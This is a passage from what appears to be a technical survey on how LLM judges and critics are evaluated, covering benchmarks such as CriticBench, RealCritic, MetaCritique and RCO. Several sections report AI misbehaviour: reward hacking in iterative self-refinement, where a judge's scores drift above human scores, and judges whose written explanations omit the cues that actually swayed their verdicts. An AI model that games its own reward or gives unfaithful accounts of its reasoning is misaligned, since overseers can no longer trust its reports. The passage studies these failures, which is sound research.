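Wang, Liu and colleagues measured this in 19 models by breaking human experts' explanations into separate reasons and counting how many appeared among each judge's top five. The two OpenAI models chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons than the other. The best models matched only about 40%. A judge may have valid reasons that the experts left out, so the low totals are weaker evidence than the difference between models with similar accuracy.

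Verdict tests often reward judges for relying on surface cues, because the answers in each pair come from different models. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) note that such answers differ in style, and that a weak model's errors may be easy to spot. They instead paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, GPT-4o, and showed each pair in both orders. As a judge, GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these pairs. The result doesn't isolate the effect of style, since they also chose questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, but it fits the JETTS examples in which judges praised the style of wrong answers.

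### Comments as a by-product of training

Developers often train judges on their verdicts alone. The judge critiques two answers, picks the better one, and earns a reward if its choice matches a human label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that a judge can guess correctly between two answers, so this training also rewards bad critiques. They compared judges' critiques with human ones for the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice but wrote a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters, 44%. Such mismatches were very rare on maths problems, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

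Gemini 2.5 Pro made the comparisons. On 49 critiques the researchers labelled by hand, this kind of comparison was right 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the variant. It can also count a critique as flawed for raising a real problem that the human missed.

The first reward for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier depended on how closely its score for a proof matched an expert's, so a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right low score earned full reward even if the errors it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the reported errors were real, and included its rating in the reward. The average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before. The second model also supplied these ratings, so some of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write critiques that this model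 rates highly.

Training a judge on verdicts can make its comments worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 judge this way, the share of human reasons it matched fell from 25% to 21%, and on creative writing from 24% to 17%. Its comments cited less evidence and became vaguer, for example claiming that code had a logical error without saying where. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. A second version, also rewarded for matching human reasons, matched 37% of them, and 25% on creative writing. During training the two versions chose the better answer about equally often, so measuring verdict accuracy would not have revealed that the first version's comments were getting worse.

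### When the stated reason did not drive the verdict

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the decision. One test is to attach an irrelevant label to each answer, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions the label.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges this way. In one experiment they labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards whichever answer had the newer date, yet its explanations never mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its explanations never mentioned dates either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but it still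 swayed their choices. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier reported that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also left such cues out of their explanations, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

An explanation like that could lead a generator to make a text clearer when clarity had not affected the verdict. Making explanations faithful wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, since a generator can't do much with the information that its answer looked old. An unfaithful explanation may also name a real flaw by chance. None of these experiments passed the explanations to a generator, so they show that stated reasons are unreliable but not how much this harms revision.

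The order in which a judge works seems to matter. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries that differed only in wording. Misleading labels about who had written the summaries changed the judges' explanations considerably, even when the verdict stayed the same. Some of the change may be harmless rephrasing, because only two judges' explanations leaned clearly towards the labels.

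When Tapwal and colleagues then revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Telling them to first consider criteria such as accuracy made almost no difference. The figure fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

### What reasoning models have changed

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. Some earlier successes had relied on access to the correct answer. Tyen and colleagues explain that two well-known methods, Reflexion and RCI, used it to decide when to stop revising. This sets the false-alarm rate *f* to zero in the formula for selective revision, so revision can't make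 a right answer wrong.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, now do much of their correcting within that chain. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counted an average of 19 checks of earlier steps and six checks of the final answer per chain. When a model corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer. Checks of the final answer are less useful, and earlier studies found that most just restate it, whether or not it is right. Any errors left in a finished answer were missed by these checks, so they are probably harder than average for the same model to find as a judge.

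Direct training in checking also helps. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much more accurate at verifying their own solutions and better at catching errors while they reasoned. DeepSeekMath-V2's generator at first tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws in them. After Shao and colleagues trained it to assess its proofs honestly, up to seven rounds of self-revision substantially raised its average score on problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Huang and colleagues could not find this kind of improvement in 2023, though the scores here came from Shao and colleagues' own verifier.

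Researchers have also begun to question whether locating errors was the main bottleneck. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* attributes much of the failure of self-correction to wrong verdicts, which hide how well models can locate and repair their errors. Its first tests therefore used an outside check to supply the verdict. Models that wrote their reasoning as separate steps located and corrected their errors better than models that wrote it as continuous text, and the larger models benefited most.

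## How is a critique scored without revising the answer?

Open-loop evaluation scores a critique without passing it to a generator for revision. Tang and colleagues borrowed the term from control theory and contrasted it with closed-loop evaluation, which scores a critique by the revision it leads to. The main open-loop methods check the judge's verdict against a known label, have a strong model or a person rate the critique, or split the critique into single statements and check each one.

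### Checking only the verdict

Two benchmarks share the name CriticBench, and both score a critique by its verdict. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, built from about 3,000 answers to maths problems, coding tasks and factual questions, each labelled right or wrong. The judge reads the question and the answer, writes an analysis of any flaws, and ends with a verdict. The judge's score is the share of its verdicts that match the labels, and the analysis itself is not scored.

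Luo and colleagues justify ignoring the analysis by citing earlier findings that models which reason correctly also tend to reach the correct final answer. That argument is weaker for verdicts than for maths answers, because a judge can easily guess a verdict. On the coding tasks, the strongest pretrained model, Google's PaLM-2-L, gave the right verdict in 54% of cases. A judge that could assess only 8% of the answers correctly and guessed at random on the rest would score the same on average, and most of its correct verdicts would have no sound analysis behind them.

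The second benchmark, *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), contains 3,825 answers from 15 datasets. Its score is F1 on the wrong answers, which combines precision (the share of rejected answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, or *t* in the formula for selective revision). The models also had to correct the answers, but correction was scored separately, so a critique got no credit for leading to a good correction.

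Slightly more than half of the answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 68.1 out of 100. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.0, but none of the other 14 models reached 68.1. A judge can also score well without writing a critique. Lin and colleagues tested ten models with and without a written analysis, and seven scored higher when they gave only a verdict. GPT-3.5 scored 69.9 without an analysis and 51.4 with one.

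### How many poor critiques pass

Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct critique a solution to each of 100 maths problems from the second CriticBench. Graduate students in science and engineering graded the critiques, and 26% were found to be poor despite a right verdict.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
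| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

Verdict matching passes every critique with the right verdict (the first column), but about a third of those were poor. The poor ones either missed the true error in a wrong solution or reported an error in one of the steps of a correct solution. Poor critiques made up 30.1% of all critiques, and verdict matching rejected only 4.1 of those 30.1 percentage points.

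The 14.6% appear to be good critiques that the measure rejected, but the grading rule inflates this figure. When the verdict was wrong, the students marked a critique as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that called a wrong solution correct and defended every step therefore counted as good, even though it would not help a generator.

The 26.0% figure is more reliable, but it comes from one critic and one subject. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that such mismatches were very rare in maths, though their judges chose between two answers instead of marking a single answer as right or wrong.

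A stricter test would require the judge to identify the error as well as reject the answer. Such a test needs data with the errors already marked. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides expert-annotated solutions with and without flaws.

### Asking a strong model or a person to rate the critique

A rating can take a critique's content into account. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic and compared it with three other models. GPT-4 and human raters scored each critique from 1 to 7. A critique with a wrong verdict could earn at most 3, and one with a right verdict earned at least 4. To earn a 7 on a wrong answer, a critique had to clearly identify the most important errors and give very actionable suggestions.

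| Critic | Average rating from GPT-4 | Average rating from people |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 4.69 | 2.91 |
| SelFee 7B | 5.49 | 3.84 |
| Shepherd 7B | 5.37 | 4.41 |
| ChatGPT | 6.25 | 4.59 |

GPT-4 rated every critic higher than people did, and the gap was widest for Alpaca, which people rated lowest. GPT-4 gave Alpaca an average of 4.69, which suggests that most of its verdicts were right, but the human raters found that most were wrong. GPT-4 also ranked SelFee above Shepherd, while people preferred Shepherd. SelFee often gave generic advice, such as adding examples to an answer that already had plenty, and GPT-4 rewarded it. Some of the gap may be because people saw the competing critiques side by side, while GPT-4 saw them one at a time.

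A rater also needs enough knowledge to check the critique. In one case only Shepherd's critique identified an error, but GPT-4 lacked the relevant fact and scored that critique low and the others high. Human raters have the same difficulty. In one example, the critique of an answer about body odour was that it should name the compound nonanal instead of nonenal, and a rater needs some chemistry to tell whether that is an improvement.

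Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend showing GPT-4 two critiques and asking which is better, because its choices then agreed better with people's. Shepherd's critiques beat Alpaca's in 87% of GPT-4's comparisons and 72% of the human ones, and beat ChatGPT's in 56% and 50%. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, also used GPT-4 and people to compare critiques from Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge, with those of other models. But a win rate depends on the opponent, so a critique can win by being less vague than its rival and still not tell the generator what to change.

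*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to score each critique by comparing it with a reference critique. GPT-4 drafted the references, and human experts checked and corrected them. GPT-4 gives each new critique 1 to 10 points, with the reference fixed at 8. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, summarising, chat, maths and code.

GPT-4 agreed with human raters much more when it had the references. On a scale where 100 means the same ranking as human raters, it scored 66.2 with the references and 47.3 without them. Human raters averaged 79.0.

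Lan and colleagues also checked whether higher-scoring critiques led to better revisions. They had the model InternLM2-20B revise answers to maths and coding tasks using critiques from three sources.

| Source of the critique | Critique score | Revised answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.24 | 7.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | 7.53 | 10.3% |
| Reference critiques | 8.00 | 50.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gaps differ greatly in size. Raising the critique score by more than five points gained about three percentage points in accuracy, while the last half point gained 40. GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the reference critiques for these tasks, so the critiques may have revealed the solutions. Either way, a score close to the reference's doesn't mean a critique is nearly as useful.

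### Splitting a critique into statements

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, replaced the single rating with a series of yes-or-no decisions. In their method, MetaCritique, GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the generator's answer. It then splits the reference critique and the candidate critique (the one being scored) into atomic statements, each making a single point.

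Precision is the share of the candidate's statements that are true. Recall is the share of the reference's statements that the candidate makes or implies. The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

Take the $80 coat again, where the generator charged tax on the original price and reached $68 instead of $66. Suppose the reference critique makes four points:

1. The total of $68 is wrong.
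2. Step 2 takes the tax on the original price.
3. The tax should be $6.
4. The total should be $66.

The candidate critique makes five statements:

| Candidate's statement | True? | Reference point covered |
|---|---|---|
| The total is wrong | Yes | 1 |
| The $20 discount is right | Yes | None |
| Step 2 takes the tax on the original price | Yes | 2 |
| The tax should be 10% of the $20 discount | No | None |
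| The total should be $62 | No | None |

Three of the five statements are true, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60. The candidate covers two of the four reference points, so recall is 2/4 = 0.50. F1 is therefore:

2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) = 0.55

A generator that followed this critique would answer $62, which is further from the right total than its first answer. A critique containing only the statement that step 2 should tax the $60, not the $80, would give the generator all it needs. But if GPT-4 credits that critique with covering only point 2, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.40, lower than the misleading critique's. A more lenient check would also credit the points that follow from the statement, so the result depends on how GPT-4 applies the rule about implied points.

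The problem is that every statement has the same weight. Adding five true but useless remarks to the misleading critique would raise its precision to 0.80 and its F1 to 0.62. An example from Sun and colleagues has a similar weakness. The candidate critique called a wrong answer correct and complained only that its justification was unclear. Five of its seven statements still counted as true, and it covered two of the five reference points, which gives an F1 of 0.51. (The paper prints 10/39, half the correct value.)

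Counting points also favours long critiques. Human-written critiques averaged 3.3 statements, while those written by models averaged 8.1. On the MetaCritique leaderboard, human critiques had the highest precision, at 83.2%, but covered fewer of the reference points. Their F1 was therefore 64.0, below GPT-3.5's 68.7 and Auto-J's 71.1. Sun and colleagues add that recall does not suit creative tasks, where good critiques can make very different suggestions.

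### Does MetaCritique agree with people?

MetaCritique's scores correlated with scores based on human labels at 0.84 for human-written critiques and 0.89 for model-written ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single rating from 1 to 7, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.39.

This comparison favours MetaCritique, though, because the human labellers made the same yes-or-no decisions about the statements GPT-4 had extracted, using the references GPT-4 had written. Sun and colleagues then calculated F1 from their labels. The high correlations therefore show that GPT-4 can check statements about as well as people can, but not that F1 matches people's overall opinion of a critique, which the labellers did not give.

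In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 revise each answer twice, using a different critique each time, and then asked GPT-4 and people which revision was better. Critiques with a higher F1 usually led to the better revision, and F1 predicted the better revision more accurately than precision or recall alone. However, GPT-4 wrote all the revisions, and critique ratings do not always predict how much a given model improves its answers.

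### Different measures, different rankings

The three kinds of score can disagree about which of two models is the better critic. Researchers have tested both Auto-J and GPT-3.5 with each kind:

| Measure | Auto-J 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on verdicts, with a written analysis (Lin and colleagues) | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Rating out of 10 against a reference (Lan and colleagues) | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| F1 on statements (Sun and colleagues) | 71.1 | 68.7 |

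The benchmarks use different questions, which may partly explain why their results conflict. Even so, a claim that one model writes better critiques than another means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

Newer measures often cover only one half of MetaCritique, either precision or recall. In 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the human reasons a critique matched, which is a form of recall and doesn't penalise invented flaws. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to check whether the errors reported in its critiques exist, which is closer to precision.

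### Where open-loop scores are useful

Verdict matching is the right test when a system uses only the verdict. Luo and colleagues had PaLM-2 write 64 answers to each maths problem. When it was unsure, it discarded the answers it judged wrong, then took a majority vote among the rest. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7%, even though no generator received a critique.

Open-loop scoring also usually takes little work, because nobody has to run a generator or grade its revisions. Verdict matching needs only a comparison with a label, and a rating needs one call to a strong model. MetaCritique needs more work, about 15 separate checks per score, because a typical model-written critique has about eight statements and the reference has seven.

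The score also has the advantage of not depending on the generator's skill. When a revision fails, the critique may have been wrong, or the generator may have ignored good advice. In RealCritic, the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so a strong problem solver can do well despite writing a weak critique. Lan and colleagues had human annotators sort bad critiques by type of failure, such as missing an error, giving no useful suggestion or calling correct content wrong. Missed errors and missing or weak suggestions were the most common. Developers could not learn which of these failures to work on from the pass rate of revised answers.

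Ratings and MetaCritique also work on tasks with no answer key, such as translation and chat, but automatic raters are least reliable on these tasks. Averaged over all the models that Lan and colleagues tested as raters, agreement with people was 23.1 out of 100 on maths and code but only 3.1 on the other five tasks. A score of 3.1 is close to guessing, even though the raters had a reference critique to compare against. Most of these models were much weaker raters than GPT-4.

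## How is a critique scored by the revision it leads to?

RealCritic scores a critique by whether the corrected answer is right. Tang and colleagues published it in January 2025, and all the models they tested date from 2024. Its 2,093 questions come from eight tests. Five cover mathematics, from school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench), and three are multiple-choice tests, mostly in science (ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-STEM).

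The model receives a question and a solution, and checks the solution step by step. At the first error it stops, explains the mistake and writes a corrected solution that keeps the earlier steps. If it finds no error, it confirms the answer. The score is the share of final answers that match the answer key.

In one example, three people mow lawns for two hours. Two of them need 48 minutes per lawn and the third needs 24. The first solution rounded each person's total down to whole lawns and added 2, 2 and 5 to get 9. According to the critique, this was wrong because the three work together, so partly mown lawns count. The correction used their combined rate, one lawn every 12 minutes, and reached the right answer, 10.

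In self-critique, the model corrects its own solutions. In cross-critique, it corrects another model's solutions, about half of which are wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the eight tests, in percent.

| Model | Solving directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
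| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique raised average accuracy only for o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, which gained 3.3 points. The largest drop among the other models was 5.1 points. Much of the loss came from GPQA and MMLU-STEM, where every model did worse. On the five maths tests, the average change for models other than o1-mini ranged from −2.6 to +0.5 points.

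o1-mini answered 81.8% of the MMLU-STEM questions correctly before self-critique and 53.8% afterwards. Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in fields that need deep expertise. Missing expertise can't be the whole explanation, because the model got most of the questions right at first. The prompt may also have contributed, since it introduces every question as a maths problem.

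o1-mini's average gain also depends heavily on two tests where its first answers were oddly poor. It scored 68.1% on ARC, where the other models scored at least 86.7%, and 20.1% on College Math, where they scored at least 40.1%. Without those two tests, self-critique would have lowered its average by 2.9 points. Still, it improved on all five maths tests, which no other model did.

RealCritic also tests repeated critique, in which a follow-up prompt asks the model if it is sure and tells it to analyse the solution again. Llama, Mistral Large and the maths version of Qwen got steadily worse over the rounds, while o1-mini kept its gains. Accuracy would decline steadily if a model fixed wrong answers and broke right ones at constant rates, and started above the accuracy those rates can sustain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) found roughly constant rates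 in its own experiments. Being asked "are you sure?" may also push a model to change a right answer.

### Criticising an answer or solving the problem again

RealCritic's score partly reflects skill at solving the problem, since the same model writes the critique and the correction. Tang and colleagues designed a check for two shortcuts: solving the problem before critiquing the solution, and finding an error but avoiding it in the correction. Reviewers found that 98 of 100 sampled responses followed the instructions, so the benchmark does not enforce the check. But a model can follow the instructions and still reach the right answer without relying on its critique. In the lawn example, a model solving the problem from scratch would probably also use the combined rate.

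The direct-solving scores provide a baseline, since they show how each model does on the same questions without a solution to criticise. Four of the six models did no better in cross-critique, where they were given one. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 55.1% in cross-critique and 58.6% by solving directly. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better in cross-critique, and o1-mini's gain partly reflects its poor direct-solving scores on ARC and College Math.

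Tang and colleagues instead compare cross-critique with a baseline of 50%, the score for approving every solution. By that standard, all six models improved the answers, by 5.1 to 15.6 points. On GSM8K, however, direct solving reaches about 90% or more, so beating 50% means little. On the three hardest maths tests, every model did better in cross-critique than by solving directly, but direct accuracy there was below 50%, so approving every solution would also have scored higher than solving directly.

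A critique is worth having only if the resulting revision beats both baselines. This happened on five of the eight tests for o1-mini. For the other models, it happened in 5 of 40 combinations of model and test, and never by more than 3.9 points. JETTS similarly evaluates judges' critiques against two baselines, comparing revision with both reranking and the first answer.

Using separate models as critic and generator removes part of the problem, because several critics can then write for the same generator, as in the comparison of CompassJudger-2 with RISE-Judge. Xi and colleagues used this setup and also ran a version in which the verdict came from an answer key, so the critic only had to give useful advice. This version comes close to measuring *u*, the share of flagged wrong answers that revision repairs, without interference from false alarms.

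### Why net change is not enough

Closed-loop studies of tasks with an answer key usually report some or all of four figures:

- accuracy after revision
- net change, which is that accuracy minus the accuracy of the first answers
- the fix rate
- the break rate

Xi and colleagues add the accuracy of the critic's verdicts.

Papers don't always divide by the same total. RealCritic reports fixes and breaks in its self-critique results as shares of all questions, so they are not fix and break rates. Most models' fixes came to less than 5%, while breaks often came to more than 10%. A model that starts at 59% accuracy and fixes its answers to 5% of all questions has fixed 12% of its wrong answers. The difference is larger for o1-mini on ARC, which fixed its answers to 68 of the 263 questions (25.85%). It had answered only about 84 wrongly, so its fix rate was about 81%.

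Two critics can produce the same net change but behave very differently. Suppose each comments on the same 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 are wrong.

| | Cautious critic | Aggressive critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 36 | 180 |
| Right answers broken | 6 | 150 |
| Net change | +3 points | +3 points |
| Accuracy after revision | 63% | 63% |
| Fix rate | 9% | 45% |
| Break rate | 1% | 25% |

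If the generator started at 80% accuracy and the fix and break rates stayed the same, the cautious critic would still gain 1 point, but the aggressive one would lose 11. If a reliable test could reject every revision that made an answer worse, the aggressive critic would instead do better, gaining 18 points on the original 1,000 answers while the cautious one gained 3.6. A developer who saw only the net change could not choose between them.

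Accuracy can stay almost the same even when a model changes many of its answers. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models reconsider their answers by asking the question again, with no critique. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question test, accuracy barely moved for either Llama 3 70B (76.3% to 76.4%) or DeepSeek 7B (57.8% to 57.6%). But Llama corrected 49% of its wrong answers and changed 15% of its right answers to wrong ones, while DeepSeek changed about 1% of each.

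A critic's measured fix and break rates also depend partly on how strongly the prompt pushes the generator to change its answers. When Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its average fix rate over three tests rose from 29% to 49%, and its break rate rose from 9% to 32%. Telling it to trust its answers lowered the two rates to 15% and 4%.

To compare models that start from different accuracies, Yang and colleagues also propose a relative score. With *a* as the accuracy of the first answers and Δ as the net change, both as fractions, their formula simplifies to:

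relative score = 1/2 + Δ / (2*a*(1 − *a*))

A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, which gives 0.67, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, which gives 0.37. Accuracy after revision alone would have made GPT-4 Turbo look like the better reviser. The score is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but large gains can push it above 1, as with o1-mini's gain on College Math in RealCritic, which would score 1.25. Because the formula uses only net change and starting accuracy, a cautious critic and an aggressive one get the same score whenever those two numbers match.

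### Critique utility, for tasks without an answer key

No answer key can show whether a summary or a chat reply has improved. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore had a judge compare each revision with the original. Their measure, critique utility, is the probability that the judge prefers a revision written with the critique to the first answer:

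critique utility = (comparisons the revision wins + half of the ties) / all comparisons

During training, the generator wrote five revisions for each critique, and Qwen2.5-72B compared each revision with the original twice, once in each order. A critique whose revisions won six of the ten comparisons, tied two and lost two would have a utility of 0.7, or 70 on the 0-to-100 scale Yu and colleagues use for their results. A utility of 50 means the judge has no overall preference between the revisions and the original.

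Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO) trains critics by rewarding them for high utility. The researchers trained five critics with 7 to 13 billion parameters and tested them with five Llama 2 and Llama 3 generators on dialogue, summarising, question answering, maths and code. For comparison, they trained the same critics on a judge's direct preferences between critiques, ignoring the revisions. In the tests, GPT-4 compared one revision per critique with the original answer and also rated the revision out of 10. The original answers averaged 5.25.

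| Feedback | Critique utility | Quality of revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (the generator revises unaided) | 72.6 | 5.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 75.8 | 6.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences between critiques | 72.9 | 6.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 6.62 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger critic without this training | 82.2 | 6.44 |

RCO raised the utility of all five critics to between 78.8 and 84.3. But revision without a critique scored 72.6, so a utility well above 50 does not show that a critique helped. Before training, three of the five critics scored below 72.6, so GPT-4 preferred the revised answers less often with their critiques than with none.

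Utility also measures how often the judge prefers the revision, not how much better the revision is. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the RCO-trained Llama 3 8B had a utility of 78.3, but the share of programs that passed their tests rose only from 35.8% to 41.1%. Most of GPT-4's preferences for the revisions therefore can't be explained by programs that started to work. GPT-4 may have preferred many revisions for clearer code or explanations, which can be real improvements.

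The results on problems with answer keys still support RCO. With critiques from the trained Llama 3 8B, the generators' average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.1% to 71.0%, compared with 58.1% using critiques from the same model before training and 54.4% when the generators revised without critiques. On the harder MATH set, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 32.3%, compared with 25.4% and 22.9%. These gains don't depend on a judge's preferences, but we can't tell from them whether the critic gave advice or just worked out the answer.

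Yu and colleagues also asked three PhD students to compare critiques of 200 answers and the revisions that followed. The trained critic's lead (its share of wins minus its share of losses) differed greatly between critiques and revisions.

| RCO-trained Llama 3 8B compared with | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 31 points | 22.5 points |
| The same model trained on preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
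| Llama 3 70B | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

The students liked the preference-trained critic's critiques nearly as much as RCO's, but they led to revisions no better than the other two critics' did. This critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions. In one case it recommended citing academic studies, and the generator made some up. The students agreed with one another on 58.5% to 63% of the critiques and 73.5% to 79.5% of the revisions, so revisions also appear easier to judge.

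### When the judge shares the critic's blind spots

If the critic and the judge that scores the revisions are both biased towards longer answers, the critic will recommend more detail and the judge will give the revision a higher score for it, even if the detail isn't needed. To avoid shared biases like this, Kumar and colleagues graded the revisions in their experiments with programs and answer keys instead of judges.

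*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of drift. GPT-3.5 acted as both judge and author, rewriting 23 college application essays over five rounds. Human readers scored the essays using the same rubric as the judge. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Human scores kept rising with the judge's only on grammar and punctuation. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

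A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only the finished essay gave scores close to the human ones, so using the same model as author and judge was not enough to cause the gap between the judge's scores and human scores. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the judge and author saw different amounts of the earlier exchange. A judge that scores revisions should therefore not see the critique or the earlier drafts, at least when it shares a model with the critic. Pan and colleagues did not test a judge and an author from different models.

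Changing the model may not remove the bias either. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which judges rated text higher when it was more predictable to them, even if another model had written it.

Yu and colleagues trained the critic with six different judges. Five of them, including the untrained critic itself, led to a final utility between 82.6 and 84.7, even though their accuracy on RewardBench, a test of verdicts, ranged from 69.7% to 90.1%. Only PairRM, whose RewardBench accuracy of 54.2% was barely better than chance, led to a clearly lower utility, 77.5. This suggests that RCO doesn't depend on a particular judge. But GPT-4 scored all six versions of the critic, so a bias it shares with the training judges would have raised the results undetected.

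A judge that shares the reviser's blind spots can also miss real improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback. When only the revision with feedback corrected the error, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the corrected one in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. In some of the other cases, it declared a tie.

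LLM judges seem to have trouble with the same errors as generators. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the corrected version in 87.7% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback itself. Another LLM judge decided which errors counted as corrected, but it agreed well with human checks on the planted errors. These tests compared two revisions, while critique utility compares a revision with the first answer. If judges have the same trouble with that comparison, utility will underestimate the benefit of critiques that point out errors the judge can't detect.

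### Leaked answers, test mix and choice of generator

A critique can raise accuracy by giving away the answer. In the example of the discounted coat, a critic could write that the total is $66, and the generator would copy it. This is fine for a developer who only wants right answers, though the critic might as well replace the generator. But the score is then a misleading measure of feedback, because it reflects the critic's ability to solve the problem. Critiques that give away answers could account for some of RCO's gains in maths, since three of the five generators were older Llama 2 models.

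*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) checks hints for leaks by giving a judge the correct answer and asking whether the hint states it or an equivalent value. The same check would work for critiques, but it allows partial solutions. It would pass a critique saying that the tax on the coat should be $6, which leaves the generator only an addition to do. It is also hard to define what counts as a leak, because a precise correction of the last step necessarily reveals the result.

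The mix of right and wrong answers also affects the score. RealCritic's cross-critique test splits them evenly, so critiques break even when the fix rate is about equal to the break rate. An accurate generator needs a much higher ratio of fixes to breaks, because more of its answers start out right. Tang and colleagues also ran a test using only wrong solutions, and three models corrected 37.5% to 41.5% of them on average. This test measures the fix rate but not the break rate, so a critic that rejects every answer is not penalized.

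Tang and colleagues' choice of solutions also makes their test harder. When several models had answered a question wrongly, they used the strongest model's solution, because it gave the critic more reasoning to examine. When several had answered correctly, they used the weakest model's, which often contained vague or mistaken steps. Polished solutions are therefore more likely to be wrong than in normal use. This penalises critics that judge by style, but it may also exaggerate how often critics turn right answers into wrong ones in practice.

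The choice of generator can reverse the conclusion about whether a critic helps. Yu and colleagues tested seven critics without RCO or preference training. With Llama 2 7B as the generator, all seven had a higher utility than unaided revision, which scored 58.7. With Llama 3 70B, all seven had a lower utility than unaided revision, which scored 87.5.

Two 2026 papers report similar results. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared small and large models as critics and as generators on writing tasks. A judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions improved only slightly more on average. Larger generators gained more from the same critiques. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) found large differences between generators even when the feedback was always correct and complete.

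Testing critiques with more than one generator helps, as long as all the generators follow the same procedure and their results are reported separately. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B without further training. However, its score compares direct answering with the whole process of sampling several answers, reranking them to select among them, and editing. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the reranking, which needs no written critique.

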